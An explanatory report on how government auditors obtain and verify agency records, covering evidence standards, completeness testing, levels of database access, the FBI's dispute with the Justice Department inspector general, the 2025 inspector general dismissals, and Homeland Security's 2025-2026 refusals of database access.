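# Inspectors general and supreme audit institutions: access to agency data and systems

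## Who audits government and what evidence they need

Government auditors check how public bodies spend money, keep accounts and run programmes, and they report their findings to a legislature, the head of the agency, or both. Most countries have a supreme audit institution, which is the state's highest public auditor. In the United States it is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in the United Kingdom the National Audit Office (NAO). The US federal government also has inspectors general, who audit and investigate from inside individual agencies.

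All of them depend on records that somebody else made. An agency's staff enter the transactions, run the databases and often prepare the copies and summaries that auditors work from. This dependence would be greater in an AI-run agency, meaning one in which AI systems make most decisions, keep the records and prepare the reports, and few staff could do that work themselves. Whether auditors could check such an agency without relying on its own account depends largely on two questions that predate AI, namely what auditors may see and how they can tell when something is missing.

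### Inspectors general, GAO and the NAO

An inspector general reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent. The president may remove them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. At many smaller agencies, the agency head appoints the inspector general. Each inspector general covers one agency's programmes and operations, including the contractors and grant recipients it pays.

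The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and is outside the executive branch. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who can be removed only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress on grounds listed in statute. GAO audits the federal government's consolidated financial statements and examines programmes across all agencies, usually because a committee has asked or a law requires it.

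The NAO serves Parliament. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, personally holds the statutory powers and is an officer of the House of Commons. According to the NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the monarch appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General after an address from the Commons, which the prime minister moves with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts. The term is ten years, and removal requires an address from both Houses. The office has about 1,100 staff. In 2025-26 it certified 413 sets of accounts and published 61 value-for-money reports.

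The inspector general has the least job security of the three heads, because the president who picks the agency's leaders can also dismiss the person who audits it. The inspector general is also the closest to the agency's records.

### Financial audits, performance audits and investigations

In a financial audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether an agency's financial statements are reliable. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), issued jointly with the council of inspectors general, adds two purposes for federal audits: reporting weaknesses in internal control (the checks an agency builds into its own processes) and breaches of significant laws, contracts and grant terms. In the UK, the auditor usually also gives a "regularity" opinion on whether income and expenditure matched Parliament's intentions.

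A financial auditor therefore needs the full population of transactions and proof that the controls over them worked. The manual lets auditors do less direct checking of transactions and balances when tests show that the controls are effective. As a result, much of a modern financial audit relies on information system controls, such as limits on who can change a record and automatic checks on data as staff enter it. Auditors who overestimate those controls will do too little checking of the figures.

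Performance auditors assess whether a programme works or gives value for money. The evidence they need depends on the question. To verify a number the agency has published, they may test a statistical sample of the underlying records. When they compare several agencies or follow a trend over years, checking every record may be impractical, so they often use figures the agencies compiled, run some overall tests, and state clearly what they did not verify. Performance audits therefore rely more than other types of audit on an agency's own analysis.

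An investigation starts from an allegation or an event and tries to establish who did what, and when. Summary statistics are little use for this, so investigators want emails, original documents, interviews and logs, which are time-stamped records a system makes of who or what carried out each action. In the US, an inspector general's investigation can end in a criminal prosecution, while in the UK, the NAO's investigations are fact-finding reports to Parliament, which it counts as part of its value-for-money work.

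### How auditors judge evidence

American government auditors follow a common set of standards known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits beginning on or after December 15, 2025, and to financial audits of periods beginning on or after that date. The changes that GAO (2024) highlighted mostly concern how audit organisations manage the quality of their own work, and the approach to evidence predates this edition.

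GAO's *Requirements* on evidence ask for two things. Evidence must be sufficient, which is a matter of quantity: there has to be enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. It must also be appropriate, which is a matter of quality, and quality has three parts:

- Relevance is the logical connection between the evidence and the issue.
- Validity is the extent to which the evidence represents what it is supposed to represent.
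- Reliability is whether the information gives consistent results when auditors measure or test it, and whether they can verify it.

A large volume of evidence does not make up for poor quality, so a million rows of unreliable agency data can be less useful than one bank statement.

The standards also rank sources of evidence, though only as a guide. Evidence that auditors observe, compute or inspect themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. Original documents are better than copies, and a knowledgeable, unbiased third party is a better source than the audited body's management. Evidence is also stronger when the agency's internal controls work. An extract is a copy of selected data that the agency takes from its own system and gives the auditor. It ranks low on most of these comparisons because it is a copy, it comes from management, and the auditor did not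 see anyone make it.

The standards allow auditors to use information that officials provide. Auditors must find out what the officials did to check that it was reliable, and may need to test or corroborate it themselves. They may also ask management to state in writing that the information is accurate and complete, which makes management responsible for it but does not independently confirm it. If the evidence is still inadequate, auditors cannot use it to support a finding. They can look for other evidence, narrow the audit's question, disclose the limitation or report the weakness as a separate finding.

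GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) sets out a more detailed method for computer data. It treats data as reliable when they fit the purpose of the audit and are sufficiently complete and accurate. Data are complete when the relevant records and fields are present and filled in, and accurate when the recorded values reflect the underlying facts. Auditors interview officials, read the system's documentation, test the data and, if doubts remain, trace records to or from source documents. They then judge the data sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. GAO lists limited or no access to the source of the data as one reason for judging reliability undetermined. An agency that withholds access can therefore leave an auditor unable to say whether its figures are right, which may suit the agency better than a finding that they are wrong.

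The guide makes two other points that matter for agencies that run on software. First, a supervisor's review of a list of exceptions is a useful control only if the system lists every exception. Second, the guide reproduces the Yellow Book's rule that auditors assume management is "neither dishonest nor of unquestioned honesty", and that they may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. This rule is sensible when forging a consistent set of records takes many people and a lot of work, but less sensible when one system produces all the records.

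### Completeness tests and reperformance

Suppose an agency made 1,000 payments of $200 last month, $200,000 in all. Twenty went to people who were not entitled to them. The auditor asks for a list of the month's payments, and an official deletes those 20 before sending it. The auditor's copy lists 980 payments, totalling $196,000.

Most of the obvious checks will pass. The list has no duplicates, blanks or impossible dates. If the official has also adjusted the control total, the record count will match the agency's own figure. If the auditor traces payments from the list back to case files, every one will have a file that supports it. Even tracing all 980 would show an error rate of zero, when the true rate is 2%.

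Reperformance would not catch the problem either. In reperformance, the auditor repeats a calculation, decision or control and compares the result with the agency's. Here, that might mean applying the legal formula to each claimant's recorded income and checking whether the answer is $200. GAO includes such work, from checking a single formula to duplicating a whole automated process, among its data tests. Reperformance is a strong test of the records an auditor has, and it finds wrong formulas and misapplied rules. But it cannot detect missing records, and errors in the inputs carry over to the result, so if the recorded income is false, the auditor will reproduce the wrong payment.

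A completeness test, which runs in the opposite direction, does catch the deletion. The auditor starts with a source outside the agency's data and traces items into it. Here, the auditor asks the agency's bank for the month's outgoing transfers, receives 1,000, and finds that 20 of them, worth $4,000, are missing from the list. In GAO's guide, too, auditors trace from source documents into the database to find gaps, and from the database back to documents to find entries that should not be there.

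The test works only if the source is independent of the agency and covers the kind of record in question. If the agency forwards the bank's file, the same official can remove the same 20 lines from it. Someone the agency wrongly refused a benefit received no payment and so doesn't appear in the bank's payment records. A test for missing refusals would need to start somewhere else, perhaps with applicants. According to GAO's guide, source documents may not exist when staff enter data straight into a system. Auditors then have to rely more on other data tests and on the system's controls, as they normally do at a fully digital agency.

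### Four levels of access

How much an auditor can find out also depends on their access to the agency's systems. There are roughly four levels of access, and the same 20 payments show what the auditor must take on trust at each one.

**Answers and documents on request.** The auditor asks officials questions and requests reports, contracts or manuals. For example, an official might reply that the agency made 980 payments and attach a summary. The auditor has to trust that the official knows the answer, is telling the truth and has sent everything relevant. It is also hard to request a document without knowing it exists. GAO's guide warns that information from agency officials may be biased whatever its format.

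**Extracts.** With a file of individual records, the auditor can sort, match and recalculate every line, which is far more than a summary allows. But the auditor must still trust the agency about what happened before the file arrived: which records its query selected, which fields it left out and whether anyone altered the result. The deletion in the example happened at this stage, though a badly written query can also lose 20 payments by accident.

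**Direct access to source systems.** Direct access gives an auditor a read-only account on a source system, the live database or software in which an agency records and carries out its work. The auditor can then run queries without asking the agency. If the agency supplies an extract of 980 payments for last month and the database holds 1,000, the auditor can see that 20 are missing. The auditor can also follow up an unexpected result the same afternoon, without a new request that tells the agency where the audit is heading. But if someone deleted the 20 payments from the database, the auditor's own query will also return 980. The auditor still has to trust that the live records are true and complete, and that the account can see all of them. The agency's administrators normally decide what the account can see. The US standards require auditors to assess computer-processed information whether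 the agency supplied it or they extracted it themselves.

**System evidence** shows how the system behaves. It includes logs, program code, configuration settings and AI models. A log could show 20 deletions, with the time and the account responsible. Code or settings could reveal a filter that hides certain payments from every screen and report. With a copy of an AI model, an auditor could reperform past decisions by running the same cases through it and comparing the results with those on file. The auditor still has to trust that the log recorded everything and that nobody could edit it, and that the code and model are the versions that were running at the time, with the same settings and instructions. If only the agency's engineers can explain the material, the auditor is again relying on answers from officials.

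An auditor with a higher level of access still needs the bank's file. An auditor who can compare a plain extract with an independent record of payments would find the 20 deletions, while one with an account on the live database and nothing to compare it with might miss them. Deep access to an agency's systems and evidence from outside them serve different purposes, and the difficult cases are those in which an auditor has neither.

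### The international norm, and how many auditors have it

The standard reference on what auditors should be able to see is the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which members of INTOSAI, the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, first adopted in 2007. The fourth of its eight principles is unrestricted access to information: audit institutions should have the powers to obtain "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to all the documents and information they need. The declaration does not define "direct", which could mean an account on a live system, or only that auditors may approach an agency without going through a minister. INTOSAI acknowledges in the preamble that no audit institution meets all of the declaration's detailed provisions. The declaration does not bind governments, so what an auditor can demand depends on national statutes.

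INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, surveys audit institutions every three years. In its *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023*, which drew on 166 institutions, 46% reported full access to information. The figure had been 70% in 2017 and 44% in 2020, according to IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020*. Despite the small rise after 2020, IDI's overall score for access fell by three points between the 2020 and 2023 surveys, because institutions that used to have access to most of what they needed now reported limited access or none. In four regions (Asia, the Arab states, the Caribbean and French-speaking Africa), 20% of institutions said the limits made it difficult to do their audit work properly.

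Emergency rules during the pandemic may explain some of the decline, though IDI found no marked difference between institutions that had audited pandemic spending and those that had not. Access tended to be better in countries with a more impartial civil service. Conditions outside the law also mattered in a later study, OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* (2026), a joint project with IDI that asked 50 audit institutions what interfered with their independence. Legal factors made up 57% of the responses. The other 43% were informal matters, such as political pressure and working relationships, which a better statute would not necessarily fix.

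The survey figures probably overstate access because the institutions report on themselves. An auditor who receives a list of 980 payments and does not know that another 20 exist may sincerely report full access. The question also covers documents and information in general, so an institution that gets every extract it requests could give the same answer as one with accounts on the live systems. IDI planned to launch the next survey in 2026.

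## The Inspector General Act and the dispute with the FBI, 2010 to 2016

One clause of the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives US inspectors general the right to see their agencies' records. The original clause covered "all" records, and from 2010 to 2016 the FBI and the Justice Department's inspector general disagreed about whether that included records that other laws keep secret. Congress rewrote the clause in 2016 to settle the question.

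### The access clause

The access clause of the Inspector General Act, now in section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, authorises an inspector general "to have timely access to all records" and other materials that are available to the agency and relate to its programmes and operations. Each of these terms leaves some room for argument.

"Timely" has no number of days attached. An agency can therefore hold up an audit for months without ever formally refusing anything.

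The access clause covers all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations "or other materials". It does not mention data, databases or software, although the subpoena clause in the same section covers data "in any medium (including electronically stored information)". Few people would deny that an electronic file is a record, but the access clause doesn't specify how the inspector general gets to see it. An agency could hand over an extract and argue that it has complied, while the inspector general could reply that the database itself is the material. Homeland Security later refused its inspector general access to databases. The wording also leaves unclear whether AI models and logs count as records.

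Records "available to" an agency include more than the records it owns. If an agency has the right to inspect a contractor's files, those files are arguably available to it. But this clause gives the inspector general access only to records that the agency has or can obtain.

Finally, the material must relate to the programmes and operations the inspector general covers. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that an inspector general's investigative powers generally extend only to matters connected with fraud, inefficiency or waste within a federal agency. Within those limits, the Act lets inspectors general make any investigation they judge "necessary or desirable".

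### Subpoenas and requests to other agencies

Inspectors general can subpoena people and companies outside the federal government, and a federal district court can enforce the subpoena if the recipient refuses. But they cannot use this power against the agencies they audit, because the Act requires them to use "procedures other than subpoenas" to get documents from federal agencies.

Inspectors general can also ask other federal agencies for information, but this right is weaker. The other agency has to help only as far as is practicable, and only if no existing statute or regulation of its own prohibits it.

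These differences affect the completeness test in the payments example, where the auditor needed an independent list of the month's 1,000 transfers. If a commercial bank made the transfers, the inspector general could subpoena the list without involving the agency. If the Treasury made them, as it does for much of the federal government, the inspector general would have to ask for the list, and the Treasury could cite its own regulations as grounds for refusing. Once the inspector general has both sets of records, the Inspector General Act exempts a computerised comparison of them from the Privacy Act's rules on agencies' data-matching programmes.

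### The FBI's objections

The FBI objected to handing over three types of information:

- Grand jury material, which concerns the secret proceedings in which a panel of citizens decides whether to bring criminal charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure restricts who may see it.
- The contents of wiretapped communications, which the Federal Wiretap Act protects.
- Consumer credit information that the FBI gets through National Security Letters, which are written demands it issues in terrorism and intelligence investigations. The letters can reveal where a person banks, lives and works. Section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how the FBI may share the results.

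The FBI had reason to be careful because an official who wrongly disclosed such information could face discipline, contempt of court or, in some cases, prosecution. But without these records, it is hard to review how agents use some of the FBI's most intrusive powers. Congress had earlier ordered the inspector general to audit the FBI's use of one such power, National Security Letters, and the audit found serious problems. The Justice Department responded in 2007 with closer supervision and regular audits of its own.

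The dispute went to the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding. The correspondence listed in its *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) shows how slowly the dispute moved. The inspector general's office set out its case in December 2010, and the FBI's general counsel replied the next month. The department asked for a formal opinion in 2011 but withdrew the request in March 2012. The deputy attorney general asked again in May 2014, and the Office of Legal Counsel answered 14 months later.

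Meanwhile, the inspector general could see the disputed material only with permission from the attorney general or the deputy attorney general. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general at the time, told the Senate that the two officials could give permission only after deciding that the review would help them manage the department (Horowitz 2015). He argued that this "wholly undercuts" an inspector general's independence. Even if the officials always agreed, an inspector general would have to persuade them that a review they did not want was useful to them.

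Other inspectors general had similar complaints. In August 2014, 47 of them, well over half, wrote to the congressional oversight committees about restrictions at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board. That December, Congress attached a condition, or rider, to the Justice Department's funding. It barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access to records, except under "an express limitation" of the Act's access clause. The inspector general had to report any breach to the appropriations committees within five days. Officials who broke the condition risked penalties under the Anti-Deficiency Act, which punishes unauthorised spending.

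### The 2015 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel first concluded that, in most cases, the three secrecy laws did not bar disclosure. Each law lets officials share information for certain law enforcement or counterintelligence purposes, and the Office took those purposes to include supervising whole programmes. A review of how the FBI conducts wiretaps would help the department's leaders supervise it, so the inspector general could have the wiretap records.

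The exceptions did not cover reviews with little or no connection to that work. The Office's examples included routine financial audits of law enforcement units and reviews that mainly concern civil cases. Someone also had to decide that an exception applied. For grand jury material, a government attorney had to judge that the disclosure would help her enforce criminal law.

In the remaining cases, the Inspector General Act, which granted access to all records, conflicted directly with the secrecy laws, which forbade disclosure. The Office resolved the conflict with two rules of interpretation. The first is that a law granting access does not override protections for highly sensitive private information unless Congress has clearly said so. The Supreme Court had applied this rule to grand jury secrecy in 1983. The second is that a specific law prevails over a general one, regardless of which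 was enacted first. The Office had already used this rule in 1988 and 2011 to limit what GAO could see.

The Office then looked for a clear statement in the Inspector General Act and found none. The Act did not name any of the three secrecy laws or contain a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law", which Congress often uses to make one statute override others. The Office considered the word "all" insufficient. It had previously decided that the CIA director's statutory access to "all intelligence related to the national security" did not extend to grand jury material, and it treated the inspector general's clause the same way.

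The Office also cited the legislative history of the 1978 Act. The Senate committee's report described the access clause as a broad mandate, but one "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes, such as the Privacy Act". The Senate also removed a House provision that would have exempted inspectors general from parts of the Privacy Act.

The inspector general's best textual argument was that the Act makes requests for information from other agencies subject to any "existing statutory restriction", but puts no such limit in the clause on an inspector general's own agency's records. Congress could have used the same words there if it had wanted that limit. The Office of Legal Counsel called this argument plausible and accepted that it might succeed "in a different interpretive context", but found an inference insufficient because it required a clear statement from Congress.

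The inspector general also pointed to a special provision for the Justice Department. It lets the attorney general stop the inspector general's work to protect certain sensitive information, but the attorney general must give written reasons, which the inspector general then sends to Congress. The inspector general argued that this procedure would have little point if officials could withhold the same information without it. The Office replied that Congress had added this power a decade after the original access clause, and that it covered a different range of information. For example, it covers the identity of a confidential source, which might not be secret under any of the three laws.

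The inspector general's office argued that the Senate report's phrase "subject to" other statutes could refer to what inspectors general did with records after receiving them. The Office of Legal Counsel had the stronger argument, because the phrase appears in a passage about access and the report discusses later disclosure separately.

The last argument concerned the 2014 rider. None of the secrecy laws mentions inspectors general, so the inspector general did not see how they could be "express" limitations of the access clause. The Office accepted that this reading was plausible and fitted the events leading up to the rider, but rejected it because courts presume that spending bills do not change other laws unless Congress makes the change unmistakable.

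Most of the dispute therefore depended on who had to show a clear statement. The Office placed that burden on the inspector general, so a merely plausible argument could not succeed. Without the burden, the comparison between the two clauses would have been a serious argument for access. The Office's concern for privacy was reasonable, since the secrecy laws protect witnesses and people under surveillance who have no say in the matter. But the inspector general was asking to see the information, not to publish it, and the same laws would still have bound his office.

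The Justice Department's inspector general responded that the opinion undermined the office's independence (DOJ OIG, 2015). In a letter to Congress, the council of inspectors general objected that the opinion "sharply curtails" the inspector general's authority to get records independently (CIGIE, 2015). Every inspector general relied on the same access clause, so other agencies could try to apply the same reasoning to their own secrecy laws. The Office of Legal Counsel took no position on whether that reasoning would hold for other agencies.

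In *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, von Spakovsky and Seibler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further, arguing that the opinion let officials withhold information at their discretion. That was not quite the Office's conclusion, which was that the law prohibited disclosure where no exception applied, leaving officials no discretion. But the Office had expressly declined to say whether officials could also withhold information that the law allowed them to share, so the critics' worry was understandable.

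### What Congress changed

Congress first fixed the problem temporarily, by attaching a differently worded rider to the department's funding for fiscal 2016. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016), issued that April, concluded that this rider, unlike the earlier one, overrode the three secrecy laws. The department now had to disregard those laws' limits when its inspector general asked for records, but only until the fiscal year ended in September.

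Congress permanently fixed the problem in December 2016 by passing the Inspector General Empowerment Act. The Act added "timely" to the access clause and supplied the phrase that the Office had looked for and not found, so inspectors general now have access "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exception is a law that expressly refers to the inspector general and expressly limits the inspector general's right of access.

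Before 2016, an inspector general who wanted secret records had to find a clear statement that Congress meant to allow access. The burden is now on the agency, which can withhold the records only if Congress clearly stated that it meant to forbid access. An old secrecy law that never mentions inspectors general is no longer enough. Adding the exception for express limits was probably wise, because the Office had warned in 2015 that even a "notwithstanding" clause might not always override a detailed secrecy law.

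The attorney general can still halt certain reviews, and the Homeland Security secretary still has a similar power, because the provisions granting these powers do name the inspector general.

Congress also kept a special procedure for grand jury material. When an inspector general asks for it, the agency head must notify the attorney general at once, and the attorney general has 15 days to decide. The attorney general must grant the request unless disclosure would be likely to:

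- interfere with a criminal investigation or prosecution
- interfere with an undercover operation
- reveal a confidential source
- seriously threaten national security
- significantly harm the country's trade or economic interests.

If the attorney general refuses an inspector general's request for grand jury material, he or she must explain why to several congressional committees within 30 days. The Justice Department's own inspector general, whose office the FBI had resisted for six years, is exempt from this procedure and therefore gained a stronger right to the material than any other inspector general.

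The new wording did not set a deadline for ordinary records or require agencies to provide access to live systems. It also did little about an agency that refuses to comply.

### Enforcing the right

When an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report the refusal to the agency head "without delay". This may work if a junior official is being obstructive, but it is less useful if the agency head decided to refuse.

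An inspector general can next turn to Congress. The Act requires inspectors general to keep Congress fully informed of serious problems in their agencies, and members can respond with hearings, public criticism or limits on funding. This eventually worked in the FBI dispute, but six years passed between the inspector general's first memorandum and the 2016 Act. The first funding condition failed because the department's own lawyers read it narrowly.

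The Act does not expressly allow an inspector general to sue the agency for records. A court can enforce a subpoena, but the Act rules out subpoenas against federal agencies. In the FBI dispute, the deciding legal opinion came from another office in the inspector general's own department. That office's lawyers may well have acted in good faith, but the inspector general had no clear way to put the question to a judge.

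The Act still refers to information that an agency has "unreasonably" refused. In 2015, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that this wording implied some refusals could be reasonable. The 2016 override makes that argument harder to use, though an agency could still try it in a dispute about timing or the form of access.

### The removals of January 2025

The Act relies on inspectors general to report refusals, so it matters how easily a president can dismiss them. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump removed 17, according to Government Executive (2025). The White House later called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* recounts that the inspectors general received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings almost immediately,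 although the right to see records stays with the office and passes to a successor.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued in February 2025, including those of the Defense, State and Veterans Affairs departments. They argued that the president had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice or a specific reason for each removal. Justice Department lawyers replied that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, from the radio station AM 920 The Answer. The lawyers pointed out that the Act states the notice requirement and the power of removal in separate sentences.

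On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had violated the Act but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that losing the chance to work for 30 more days was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify a court order, and that if she did reinstate them, the president could give notice and lawfully remove them a month later. By the time she ruled, he had nominated replacements for four of the eight.

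Under this reasoning, the notice requirement gives Congress time to object to a dismissal but does not keep an inspector general in office. An inspector general pressing an agency for records has to consider that the president can end the dispute by dismissing him or her, and that a court may not reverse even an unlawful dismissal. Some will persist, but others may settle for the extract the agency offers.

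Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The president won that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision invalidates the commissioners' protections against removal and probably those of officials at similar commissions. The Inspector General Act, by contrast, lets the president remove an inspector general for any reason and only requires him to give Congress his reasons in advance. Reyes had not decided whether even that requirement is constitutional, and the government now has a stronger basis for arguing that it isn't.

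The case was still open in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which would let her decide it without a trial. As of July 22, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket showed no appeal against her 2025 ruling. The court may still award the inspectors general back pay, but that ruling makes reinstatement unlikely.

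## Homeland Security's refusal of database access, 2025 to 2026

The 2016 amendments gave inspectors general a strong right to secret records but left open whether they could have accounts on the databases that hold those records. The Department of Homeland Security and its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, clashed over this in 2025. On March 2, 2026, Cuffari wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached Cuffari's letter and its table of 11 refusals to his own letter.

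Cuffari's letter gives one side of the dispute, and his record is mixed. In 2024, according to Government Executive, a committee of inspectors general and other investigators substantiated allegations that he had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, mostly related to an outside investigation into former employees. But the department has confirmed in its own statements that it was withholding access, and mainly disputes who was at fault.

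### The 11 refusals

The agencies involved are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which deals with the US intelligence agencies for the department.

| Date of request | What the inspector general's office wanted | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Enforcement Integrated Database (ICE) | Many audits, risk analysis | ICE revoked access on November 19, 2025 |
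| January 10, 2025 | BorderStat (CBP) | Audit | CBP refused direct access |
| April 3, 2025 | Counterintelligence Information Management System (Intelligence and Analysis) | Criminal investigation | Intelligence and Analysis blocked access |
| May 23, 2025 | TECS (CBP) | Audit | CBP refused access |
| May 2025 | Integrated Security Management System (department-wide) | Criminal investigations | The department revoked standing access on September 29, 2025 |
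| July 18, 2025 | Secure Flight (TSA) | Audit | TSA supplied extracts only |
| August 11, 2025 | Unified Immigration Portal (CBP) | Risk assessments | CBP offered predefined extracts only |
| September 5, 2025 | Another agency's secret intelligence programme | Review of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump | Intelligence and Analysis would not complete the clearance |
| September 16, 2025 | Counterintelligence Information Management System | Audit | Intelligence and Analysis blocked access |
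| September 24, 2025 | Integrated Decision Support system (ICE) | Audit | ICE refused access |
| October 24, 2025 | Another agency's secret intelligence programme | Criminal investigation | Intelligence and Analysis would not complete the clearance |

### What the auditors could not do

The Enforcement Integrated Database holds records of people whom immigration officers arrest, detain and deport. Cuffari's office had access to it for about ten years and used it in audits and to decide what to audit next. ICE ended that access at CBP's request, so the auditors now have to ask for extracts.

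BorderStat is a data warehouse with up-to-date information about border crossings and inspections. Cuffari's office said that without direct access it could not independently assess whether the data were complete or reliable. Direct access would only partly solve that problem, because the warehouse is a copy that software assembles from other systems. A record lost during copying would be missing from both the warehouse and any extract. To find it, the auditors would have to start from the systems in which officers enter the records.

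CBP uses TECS when screening and admitting travellers. The system's official description, quoted in Padilla (2026), covers "law enforcement, inspection, intelligence-gathering, and operational records". The auditors wanted access to TECS for an audit of TSA, so CBP's refusal affected oversight of a different agency.

Padilla's letter also suggests what an auditor might look for in TECS. It relays a whistleblower's allegation that immigration staff were under pressure to enter likely false records about supposed unlawful voters. Staff allegedly had a quota of 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each. If a TECS account showed who created each record and when, auditors could quickly check whether the pace of work matched the allegation. They would need other evidence, such as citizenship records, to establish whether the entries were false.

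#### Secure Flight

TSA uses Secure Flight to check airline passengers against government watch lists before they board. The agency refused the auditors direct access but sent them extracts. Cuffari's office reported that it could not validate the information in the extracts or carry out a comprehensive risk analysis.

Suppose the auditors want to know whether TSA checks every passenger. An airline carried 10,000 people on a particular day, and TSA's extract lists 9,950 of them. The auditors could not detect the gap from the extract alone. They could find it with the airline's passenger list, which they might be able to subpoena, but they could not tell from that list why 50 people were missing from the extract.

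Auditors who have only the extract and the airline's list cannot tell why those 50 passengers are missing from the extract. With an account, they could search for them in the live database. If the records are there, TSA's query failed to copy them, which is an inconvenience for the auditors, but TSA may well have checked the passengers properly. If the records aren't there, someone may have deleted them, or TSA may never have received the passengers' details and so never checked them, which would be a security failure.

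Under GAO's method, the auditors might then have to call the data's reliability undetermined, however much data TSA had supplied.

#### The Unified Immigration Portal

CBP's portal contains data on its enforcement activity, including arrests, detentions and releases. CBP would provide only predefined extracts, so the records and fields had to be chosen before the auditors had seen any data. For example, if an extract gave each person's arrest and release dates but not where CBP held them, the auditors could calculate the average length of detention. But if most of the longest detentions happened at one station, the auditors could not see that and might not think to ask about it.

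The office wanted the portal to analyse the data in real time and identify new risks and trends, which would help it choose future audits, rather than for a particular audit. Restrictions at this stage can do more harm than restrictions during an audit, because auditors may never open an audit into a problem that the extract does not show. However, this is also when auditors find it hardest to explain in advance what they are looking for.

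#### The criminal investigations

The refusal that Cuffari considered most serious concerned a criminal case. In early 2025, another federal law enforcement agency asked his office to join an investigation with national security implications. On April 3, the office requested access to the counterintelligence database. In July, the department agreed to provide it if the Director of National Intelligence authorised it. The office obtained that authorisation on September 5, but Intelligence and Analysis still refused.

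According to Cuffari, the department's proposed conditions would have forced his investigators to reveal details of the case to people with no need to know them. Some of those people might have had a connection to the suspects or the allegations. They could also have become witnesses in a later trial, because they would know what the investigators had done and what evidence they had.

Losing access to the Integrated Security Management System caused a similar problem. This database has detailed information about employees and contractors who are eligible to see classified material. Direct access was useful mainly because an investigator could look up a suspect without telling anyone, so the suspect didn't find out. Now the investigator must make a request for each case, which can reveal the suspect's name to colleagues.

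The two refusals over secret intelligence programmes differed from the others because the information belonged to agencies outside the department, and those agencies had approved access. Intelligence and Analysis only had to carry out the "indoctrination", the formal briefing that admits someone to such a programme. Cuffari called this step purely ministerial, meaning the officials had no decision to make. He said the refusal had stalled his review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats to the people it protects.

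### The department's case and Cuffari's reply

Cuffari asked Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem for help on December 19, 2025. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied on January 30, 2026. Percival wanted more justification for the requests, under a framework of "six distinct variables". He described Cuffari's office as seeking "continuous, unlimited, and real time access to all information systems", and suggested that it might go on "fishing expeditions". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), Percival also wrote that notifying Congress of access problems would be in "bad faith and bordering on material misrepresentation". Percival's assistant asked Cuffari to give Congress the reply if he notified it anyway.

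Noem defended the department's position at a House hearing on March 4, according to QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he’s been ‘systematically obstructed’* (2026), a repost of an article from The Hill. She said Cuffari could have access to anything in the department if he provided a scoping memo, which sets out what a review will cover. She claimed every other inspector general did this. In her view, Cuffari wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department".

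The department then narrowed her claim, saying it required a scoping memo for access to classified databases. It argued that anyone who sees classified information must have a need to know it, and that much of the information on its classified servers belongs to other intelligence agencies. It said it was ready to give Cuffari access once he agreed on the scope.

There is a reasonable argument for restricting direct access to databases. A document request covers only the document requested, but a person with an account can search for anything the account can reach. Officials who don't know the purpose of a search cannot judge whether the searcher needs the information. Agencies that share intelligence with Homeland Security also have an interest in who reads it.

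Cuffari's main reply was that the Inspector General Act allows only two grounds for refusal and that Percival had relied on neither. The grounds are a law that expressly refers to the inspector general and limits his access, and a formal decision by the secretary to restrict sensitive work. Cuffari added that federal agencies should always cooperate with federal criminal investigations, and cited a 1997 appeals court decision to argue that they have no institutional privilege to withhold records from criminal investigators.

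Cuffari also denied asking for continuous access to every system, and wrote that letting staff search records without a clear purpose would be inefficient and an abuse of his authority. His office already tells the agency in writing what it will examine and why at the start of every audit, inspection or evaluation, and he could not see what else Percival needed.

The demand for a scoping memo makes more sense for some of the 11 refusals than for others. Six concern audits or reviews, for which the agencies should already have had the written notice that Cuffari describes. Three concern criminal investigations, where a memo might alert a suspect. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, told The Hill that he had never considered giving his department such a memo for an investigation and had never heard of another inspector general doing so. He accepted that Homeland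 Security might be able to restrict classified information.

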